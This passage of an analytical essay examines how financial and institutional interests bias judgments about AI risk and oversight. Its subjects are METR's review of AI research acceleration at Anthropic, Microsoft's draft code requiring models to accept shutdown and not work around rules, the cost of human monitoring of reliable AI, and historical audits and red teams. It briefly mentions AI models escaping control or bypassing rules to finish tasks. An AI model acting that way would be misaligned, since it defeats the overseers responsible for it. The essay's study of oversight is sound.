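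Brinsa explains how uncertain some of the numbers are. In METR's main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026 to AI, but called this a subjective estimate.

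Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail. So although staff had the closest view, their estimates were a poor guide to how much faster the company as a whole was progressing.

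METR had no obvious wish to find a large effect. Its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Because the result surprised them, it is less likely to have come from motivated reasoning.

Outsiders can't retrace the evaluators' reasoning, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

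A company would want to hide a valuable research method whether or not the hidden evidence was embarrassing, so the redactions alone are weak evidence of motive. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let people who don't sell AI read the evidence, although members of Congress have their own interests.

### A warning in the prospectus

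An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic wrote in an early amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a later amendment, filed on 10 November, in which the company said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on future models and its overall progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

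One day earlier, Anthropic had written in a technical document about Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The reassurance in August lasted less than three months. METR had published its assessment on 5 November, but Anthropic had seen it earlier to redact it, so the dates don't show whether METR changed the company's mind.

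A company has two incentives to make such an admission in its prospectus. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out a material risk, so the company's lawyers want every danger listed. Investors also learn from the same sentence that the company's research is accelerating, which may make the shares more attractive. The admission is therefore a weaker statement against interest than it first appears.

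Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, news that moved the share price by 1% would change the value of shareholders' holdings by $15 billion. Even an honest employee who owns shares has a financial reason to hope that the next safety test goes well.

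### Who inside a developer can say no?

A company can reduce this pressure by giving somebody the job of resisting it. Banks have chief risk officers, for example, and internal auditors who don't report to the people whose work they check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for similar arrangements in the published safety policies of 12 AI developers, using 65 weighted criteria.

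The median score among the 12 developers for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven developers scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Many policies also used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

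Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could do better without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, a safety organisation, and scored the companies against a framework that one of them had helped to write. SaferAI gains if that framework becomes the standard. The scores were also based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in writing. But the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can challenge any score it thinks is unfair. They also conceded that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

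Without an independent officer or auditor, an employee with doubts may have little choice but to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Leaving a company about to go public is costly, so the resignation is good evidence that Coxon meant it, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer employee who had such doubts.

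### Are warnings of danger good for business?

Some critics accuse developers of the opposite bias, saying they profit from fear. A company that warns its product could escape human control also advertises how powerful the product is. The warning may attract engineers who want to work on something important and investors who want a stake in it.

The second part of the charge is about regulation. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. Suppose a new safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could easily afford to spend 0.5% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to close. The large company could therefore gain from the law even if it sincerely believes in it.

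*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, makes both accusations. It says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the letter, also accused Anthropic in its announcement of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The center objected too that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause development even if its rivals did not, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

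Accusations that a company lobbies for self-serving rules and that it lobbies to weaken safety bills can both be true if the company supports the rules it already meets and resists those that would burden it. The drafts of those bills could help establish whether Anthropic did this, by showing whether the changes it requested would have loosened duties it had yet to meet.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the letter directly, but its leaders had already given their general defence. Nate Soares, who signed the letter and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises that defence critically in his post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In his summary, leaders of AI companies argue that they can't stop the race by themselves but can run it more safely than their competitors, and that a company that paused alone would only hand the lead to someone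 less careful.

This argument could be correct, but it is also extremely convenient, because it implies that the company should keep doing what makes it rich. Soares doesn't claim to know whether building such a technology can be moral under these circumstances, but argues that anyone who tries to build it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if everyone does. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts a leading company less than one trying to catch up, because the leader keeps its lead. So Amodei's call is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause by Anthropic alone would have been.

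Anthropic's prospectus counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, which is that the company uses fear of extinction to sell shares. If it did, the prospectus should emphasize that fear, but Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned the danger only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. This is also awkward for Anthropic, because a company that believes its public warnings has good reason to repeat them to future shareholders.

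Other evidence could help to separate belief from salesmanship. Private messages are useful, as they were in the Pentagon dispute. So are disclosures that frighten people without making the product more appealing, such as a developer's admission that it overlooked a gap in a weapons filter for eleven months. A claim that AI will soon outthink humanity is less useful because it also suggests a powerful product. Researchers could also compare what employees predict before and after they sell their shares. If employees fear the technology less after selling, that would support the marketing theory.

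Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned about a company persuading itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". This is a charge of motivated reasoning, not lying, so proof that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would not refute it.

### An unusual coalition

More than 1,000 people signed the letter within a week. The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Soares and Max Tegmark, who campaign against the race to build superintelligence, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

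Agreement among people with opposite stakes is stronger evidence than the same number of signatures from one camp, but only for what they agreed on. The letter attributes to Anthropic the warning that AI could escape human control. Someone who thinks that warning is nonsense could sign to condemn the company for using it, while Soares could sign because he believes it. The coalition is evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone can control its models.

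Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which shares openly available models. The mathematicians have no such stake, but their expertise gives them no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. Thomas Dietterich is a retired computer scientist and former president of the main American association for AI research. He comes closer to the well-informed, independent witness that Lahsen's study of climate modellers suggests, but he would still have to judge the company from outside.

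Some of these accusations are easier to check than others. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy to see whether a commitment to pause was removed. The claim that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is harder to check, because the letter's signatories set no standard for a safe one. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy higher than those of its rivals, but they did so before the change in February. The signatories explain that they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Their complaint is that its conduct doesn't match its image, which could be fair even if every competitor were worse.

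Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the letter as a response to the coming share offering. The timing gave investors a warning when they could use it, and gave a campaigning organisation the largest audience it was likely to get.

### Companies that sell control

Microsoft has taken a different commercial position by promoting control. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models, which it intends to use in developing models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

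*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft code puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence. He wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026).

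Nadella's advice is sensible, and it also suits Microsoft very well. The company sells software that controls which employees and programs may open which files, so a customer who starts to see AI as a possible insider threat has a reason to buy more of that software. Microsoft also sells AI, and gains if customers believe the threat is manageable. A security engineer with nothing to sell might still recommend the same thing, because limiting what any single user can do is ordinary good practice.

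The code states what Microsoft wants and is not evidence of how a model behaves. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models when it published it. Useful evidence will come from interrupting the finished models during long tasks and counting how often they stop. Customers can also watch how Microsoft responds when a model fails a task because the code forbids a shortcut, and so scores worse than a rival that takes it. If Microsoft accepts the lower score, its commitment will be much more believable.

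### What customers pay for attention

Companies that buy AI models must decide whether to pay people to monitor them. These companies gain from telling regulators and their own clients that a person checks the AI's work. They also save money if that person checks quickly or hardly at all.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, studied why customers find it so hard to use pay to get people to check AI output attentively. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their result as a paradox in which a more reliable AI system makes human oversight more expensive. A person who checks work that is nearly always correct makes an effort every time but almost never finds an error.

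A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that checking one item costs the worker $1 worth of effort, that a careful check always finds an error if there is one, and that the employer pays only for errors caught. The worker will bother to check only if the expected reward covers the effort:

reward per catch × chance of an error ≥ $1

| Errors in the AI's work | Smallest reward per catch that makes checking worthwhile | Average wait for a catch at 200 items a day |
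|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | Half a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | 50 days |

The employer pays an average of $1 per item in every row, but for the same money, checking catches a hundredth as many errors in the last row as in the first. Suppose each missed error costs the employer $5,000. If one item in 100 has an error, checking an item saves $50 on average and costs $1. If one item in 10,000 has an error, checking saves an average of 50 cents and still costs $1, so the employer loses money.

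The average also doesn't show the risk to a worker who is paid only for errors found. If one item in 10,000 has an error, someone who carefully checks 10,000 items has about a 37% chance of finding none and earning nothing for 50 days' work. Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk. A flat wage removes the risk, but it also removes the reward for looking, and for weeks the employer couldn't tell a careful checker from one who clicked "approve" on everything.

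According to the Wharton summary, a rational employer may respond by delaying adopting better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. An employer could also add known errors to the work. With 99 planted errors and one real one in every 10,000 items, the required reward per error falls back to $100, though the total paid in rewards stays the same.

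The paradox is about cost and doesn't show that people are incapable of checking. If a missed error costs $1 million instead of $5,000, checking at one error in 10,000 saves $100 for each dollar spent, so the employer should pay for it. A customer who says that no one can supervise such a reliable system may mean only that its own losses from a missed error are too small to justify paying a checker. If the losses fall on patients or passengers instead, the customer's calculation omits most of those losses.

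Customers who insist that their staff supervise the AI could publish how many items each person checks in an hour and how many planted errors that person finds, which would be better evidence than an organisation chart.

### People whose standing depends on the danger

Safety researchers and campaigners also have a stake in the answer. They get more donations, jobs and invitations to testify when the public is afraid, and an institute founded to prevent a catastrophe would find it hard to say that the catastrophe was unlikely. Their warnings deserve the same skepticism as a vendor's reassurances, unless they come with evidence that others can check.

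METR's standing grows with the danger from AI, yet it twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from existing models was low or very low. Those statements went against its interest as a group that studies dangerous AI, although METR also has a reason to agree with the companies it reviews, because it needs their cooperation. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold. Four days later Anthropic announced that it had, though it based this on its expectations. Cotra has an interest in alarm and Anthropic has an interest in calm, and this single forecast favoured Cotra.

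Campaigners' ratings are harder to assess because they depend so heavily on the choice of criteria. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered one set of ratings in July. Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, spoke to Axios of "big, flashing red warning lights". The French developer Mistral replied that the method penalised companies like itself that publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). With the weights, its customers can adapt a model and build in the safeguards they need. Mistral also warned against letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

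Mistral's business depends on open weights, so it would probably defend them in any case. Its argument still identifies a real choice between control by the user and control by the developer. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can inspect it and refuse an update, which gives the hospital more control. But Mistral can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, or stop them from removing the safeguards. Open weights will score lower if the rating is based on whether the developer can stop a model, and may score higher if it is based on whether the user can, so the two sides could agree on every fact about the model and still rate it differently.

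Academics who think the danger is exaggerated also have reputations to protect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and that institutions will adopt it slowly enough to adjust. They had already written the book *AI Snake Oil*, and writers known for deflating claims about AI would find it embarrassing to endorse one. But they have no model to sell, and readers can test their argument against events. METR's finding somewhat weakens the argument about slow adoption, because a developer can use AI to build AI without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The finding doesn't refute their point about other institutions, since a hospital or bank may still take years to adopt a model built in months.

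## Have red teams and outside reviews corrected such bias in the past?

When people suspect that an organisation is judging its own case, they usually call for an outside reviewer or a red team. Both remedies have a long but mixed record. The best evidence that changing a reviewer's position can change the verdict comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

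Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees. Because the fee was lower than that, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

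With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old arrangement. A lottery placed the rest under a new one with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings;
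- in the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat readings earned more than those whose figures did not.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at some plants still under the old arrangement. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old arrangement falsely showed compliance.

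Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. But they still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, when the true figure was 14%. Firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

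The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall. The fall was clear for water pollution but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollution. Nearly all of the overall fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because the regulator gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power and water, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

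It is harder to say which of the four changes made the auditors more honest, because the researchers introduced them together. The experiment gives no separate result for random assignment or for pay from the pool. Two comparisons offer weaker evidence about the rest. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been repeated also became more accurate, even at plants under the old arrangement. Higher pay alone probably did little, since an auditor could take the money and keep inventing figures.

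The parts also depend on each other. Suppose an auditor saves 20,000 rupees by making up the readings, and engineers repeat one reading in five. Cheating then pays unless being caught costs the auditor more than

20,000 ÷ 0.2 = 100,000 rupees

That is more than the fee for two audits, so a repeat visit worries only an auditor who expects to lose future work. If the plants hire the auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency gets more work.

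The experiment is stronger evidence about corruption than about honest bias. An auditor who invents a number knows it, while an engineer who is too confident in a human operator may not realise it. It also helped that anyone with the right instrument could measure the pollution again, a direct check that few claims about human oversight allow.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment, though they leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules require auditors to keep information about the plant strictly confidential, and if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things'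 *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Outsiders with a bias of their own

The auditors in Gujarat were biased towards their clients, but outsiders with no client can also be biased, as the CIA discovered in 1976. A board of presidential advisers believed that official estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. It had some reason to worry, because estimates in the 1960s had predicted too few Soviet missiles. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the board's opinion led to an experiment in which outsiders, called Team B, judged the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts.

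William Colby, the CIA's director, refused to allow the exercise, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three panels, which examined Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and intentions. The third panel became by far the most controversial. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led it, and its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the people Bush selected "outsiders not known for underestimating the Soviet threat".

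Team B concluded that the official analysts had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing and expected a rapid military expansion. In one passage it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet system that could find submarines without using sound as a sign that one might already be in service. After most of the records had become public, Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, found that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong.

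Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes at issue in 1976, such as looking at each of an adversary's weapons programmes in isolation. That may be a fair criticism of their method, but a team can find a real fault in someone's reasoning and still reach a worse answer. The Senate committee examined only the procedure and avoided the question of who was right.

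The panel could have reached its conclusion without a contract or a fee at stake. The bias probably came in when sponsors who already suspected that the estimates were too low got a panel that shared their suspicion. Adding a second group of outsiders who thought the estimates were too high would have made the exercise far more informative. If both groups had revised their estimates in the same direction after reading the files, the revisions would probably have been due to the evidence in them.

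Having to judge Soviet intentions made matters worse. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, saw some sense in having outsiders assess what Soviet weapons could do, but thought it impractical for them to assess what Soviet leaders wanted. Trevor Gardner had also picked members of the Tea Pot Committee hoping for a particular effect, yet its forecast about long-range missiles held up. That committee was judging how much warheads would weigh and how accurate they needed to be, so it had less room to read its own beliefs into the evidence.

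### A war game that had to reach its ending

In the summer of 2002, the US military gave a red team much less freedom than Team B, which could reach its own conclusions. *Millennium Challenge 2002* was a war game in which a "Blue" American force fought a "Red" enemy in the Persian Gulf, partly with real troops and partly in computer simulations. It involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, and cost $250 million. The command wanted to assess a concept it had been developing, Rapid Decisive Operations, which relied on superior information to win quickly.

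Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes the command's plan for analysing the game. The plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include rejecting it.

Red knew that Blue could intercept its electronic messages, so it sent sensitive ones by courier and used flashing lights instead of radio to direct aircraft on the ground. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved more ships into the Gulf, Van Riper attacked first, using aircraft, ships and missiles together. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The officials controlling the game ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships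 or amphibious ships. Van Riper reports that they decided the losses by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

That decision is defensible by itself. Thousands of people had gathered to train, real parachute drops and landings had fixed dates, and the participants would have learned little if the game had stopped after a few days. A later check also found that a simulation error had exaggerated Red's success, though correcting it saved only one ship. The controllers could have recorded Blue's defeat as the outcome of the first round, then put the ships back and started a new one.

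From 29 July, however, the exercise director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's subordinates. Red units had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue couldn't gather enough troops to capture four islands, the controllers had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue's intelligence systems also couldn't locate the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day until the date they had set for his death.

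Van Riper had a reputation as a commander to protect and may have been annoyed at losing control of his forces. But he quoted the controllers' messages at length, and he judged that several of the restrictions had little effect on the results. He argued that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and possibly win. The exercise may still have taught its participants something after that date, but it was poor evidence that the concept would defeat such an enemy.

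*Army Times* quoted Van Riper in 2002 calling the game "rigged", but the public couldn't read his reasons because the report was secret. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), a researcher there requested the report in 2013. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

### Why red teams fail

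The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, looked at Millennium Challenge a year after it took place. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), its task force called the game "more demonstration than experiment". Representatives of the command that had run the game told the task force that red teams should start work earlier, before money, egos and careers depended on a concept. This admission was awkward for them, so it deserves some weight.

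The board found an older example in Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. During a war game that spring, the admiral in charge set aside umpires' rulings that went against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, but nobody had a clear answer or prepared one. American carriers did appear there, and Japan lost the battle. The story comes from a book by two Japanese officers, and historians have since found errors in other parts of it.

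Red teams can also fail without interference. The board described teams that tried to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear, teams that worked so far from decision-makers that nobody listened, and teams that lost their sponsor's trust by leaking. Team B's conclusions had reached the newspapers before the end of 1976. The board added that organisations in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them.

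Ignoring a red team has the same effect as overruling it. For more than ten years, the American missile defence programme had small groups of young officers and engineers try to fool its defences. They received no secret information and worked with commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools. They designed and often built countermeasures, some of which worked in flight tests. The board could not tell whether their work had much influence on the programme.

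A Navy programme did better. Since the early 1970s it has looked for ways an enemy might find and attack America's missile submarines. The board credited its long life to steady funding, skilled staff, access to the submarines' secrets, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who received the findings and had the power to act on them. It also helped that part of the Navy gained from bad news about American submarines, because each weakness the team found in them suggested a way to hunt enemy ones.

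The board had interests too. Its members had served on red teams, and it recommended more of them. It also wrote that a 1998 commission on missile threats had perhaps influenced the missile defence programme more than any other outside review. The commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was by 2003 the defence secretary whom the board advised. The praise may be deserved, since it concerned the commission's influence and not its accuracy. But the board's criticism of Millennium Challenge, a showpiece of Rumsfeld's plans to transform the military, was harder to give than this praise and is better evidence of its independence.

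### A permanent office for testing weapons

A red team disbands when its task ends, and a sponsor who dislikes the result can decline to appoint another. In 1983 Congress tried a more durable arrangement by creating a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon but outside the armed services. It did so because the services were both developing weapons and running the tests used to decide whether to buy them, and members of both parties suspected that the tests were too easy.

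The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Before a major weapon can enter full production, the director must report whether its tests were adequate and whether they showed that it works in realistic combat. The director can't cancel a weapon, and one with a bad report can still go into production, but the secretary and Congress have to make that choice knowing the report's findings.

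In 1985, for example, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent well over a billion dollars, after realistic tests showed that it was little better than existing weapons. The Pentagon's new testing office deserves only part of the credit, because journalists and members of Congress had been criticizing the gun for years.

The office is vulnerable because it depends on the Pentagon for staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own testers, so the cuts will not necessarily reduce the number of tests. But those testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, which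 is why the office was created.

Hegseth was responsible for the programmes that the office assessed, so he had something to gain from a smaller office. His interest doesn't prove that the office was efficient before the cut. A better way to judge the cut would be to compare the office's reports from before and after it, counting how many weapons the office covered, how many tests its staff attended and how many serious faults it found that the services had missed.

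The cut left the office's legal duties in place. Those duties matter a great deal for human oversight in 2026 because the Pentagon is developing Golden Dome and planning a command for autonomous weapons. A realistic test of whether an operator can stop such a weapon needs observers to follow the operator, the machine and the target at the same time. Congress can require an independent report on the results, but a defence secretary has considerable influence over how many people are available to write it.

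### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Britain's Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case concluding that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are tolerable.

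Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published *The Nimrod Review*, the report of his investigation, in October 2009. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had written the safety case. It had left around 40% of the hazards unresolved, and Haddon-Cave found that it had given the ministry the impression that the job was complete. The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, supported the safety case without properly checking BAE's reports. The ministry's own Nimrod team then accepted the work.

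According to Haddon-Cave, people in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The safety case covered the compartment where fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, but it underrated the danger of fire there.

QinetiQ, the adviser, was independent of the manufacturer, but its customer was the ministry's Nimrod team, which wanted the safety case finished and signed. Finding serious faults would have caused that customer delay and expense. The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the American regulator had a more obvious conflict, because Boeing paid their wages.

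Haddon-Cave recommended a stronger and more independent regulator for military aircraft, and Britain set one up in 2010. Unlike QinetiQ's review, his inquiry took place after 14 deaths, with the families waiting for answers. He could name the companies and individuals he held responsible, a freedom few reviewers have before an accident.

### When an auditor accuses the auditors

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had questioned the Army's figures for Patriot. In 2002 it reported on a missile defence test from June 1997, in which a sensor from the main contractor, Boeing, flew past a mock warhead and several decoys. The test was meant to show whether software from Boeing's subcontractor, TRW, could distinguish the warhead from the decoys. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, had accused the company of misrepresenting how well its technology worked. The GAO found that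 the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the government.

Subrata Ghoshroy, an engineer and the GAO's technical analyst on the audit, publicly disputed this in 2006. He accused the GAO of ignoring evidence of manipulated data and false statements, and of favouring the contractors in its report. The GAO rejected the accusations and stood by its report.

Ghoshroy had inside knowledge of the evidence, and he risked his standing with other government agencies by accusing a former employer. But by then he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the physicist Theodore Postol had long argued that the test was fraudulent, so he had colleagues who would welcome the accusation. The GAO had no financial stake in the missile, but admitting that it had overlooked fraud would have harmed its reputation.

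Specialists whom both sides accepted might settle the dispute if they could analyse the sensor's raw data, but much of the technical evidence was secret. The two sides' interests can't show which of them is right. Part of the disagreement may also be about the question the GAO chose to answer. A contractor can disclose a faulty sensor in a technical report and still describe the test as a success elsewhere. An auditor asked whether the company disclosed the fault could then truthfully answer yes, but that answer would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the sensor worked.

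### Who chooses, pays, publishes and acts

These reviews differed in four ways that seem to have affected how well they worked.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Who paid | Who could publish the findings | Who had to act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old arrangement | The plant | The plant | The regulator received them | The regulator, which didn't trust them |
| Gujarat, new arrangement | A lottery | A central pool | The regulator received them | The regulator, which punished the worst polluters |
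| Team B | The CIA's director, urged on by critics of the estimates | The government | The government, though they leaked | The CIA |
| Millennium Challenge | The command testing its own concept | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The same command |
| Navy submarine programme | The Navy | The Navy | The Navy, which kept them secret | A senior official outside the submarine programme |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry's Nimrod team | The ministry | The ministry | The same Nimrod team |

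The choice of reviewers matters even when nobody's income depends on the answer, as Team B showed. Choosing them by lottery solves the problem if there are many competent reviewers. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but only a few people may understand a new weapon or AI system well enough to judge it. The 1981 Task Force on cockpit crews borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no side in the dispute. If there are no neutral experts, each side could name half the reviewers, and the reviewers could publish their remaining disagreements.

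The source of a review's funding seems to matter less than whether an unfavorable report would hurt the person who controls the money. The Navy funded a decades-long search for weaknesses in its own submarines. QinetiQ's fee also came from a government customer, but the people it dealt with wanted the work finished. A reviewer whose next contract depends on such people has a reason to please them, whether they work for a company or a ministry.

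Publication is most useful when the people who receive the findings have a reason to suppress them. The Navy's team could work in secret because its reports went to someone who had the power to fix problems and did not run the submarine programme. Van Riper had no such reader, but if he had been free to publish in 2002, members of Congress could have asked why Red's forces on two islands had surrendered on instruction. A published list of weaknesses also helps an enemy, so a reviewer could publish the verdict and the restrictions on the test while keeping the technical details secret.

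Someone also has to act on the findings. Even in Gujarat, accurate audits changed little at plants only slightly over the limit, because the regulator seldom punished them severely. The engineers who built countermeasures to missile defences successfully flight-tested them, but may still have changed very little.

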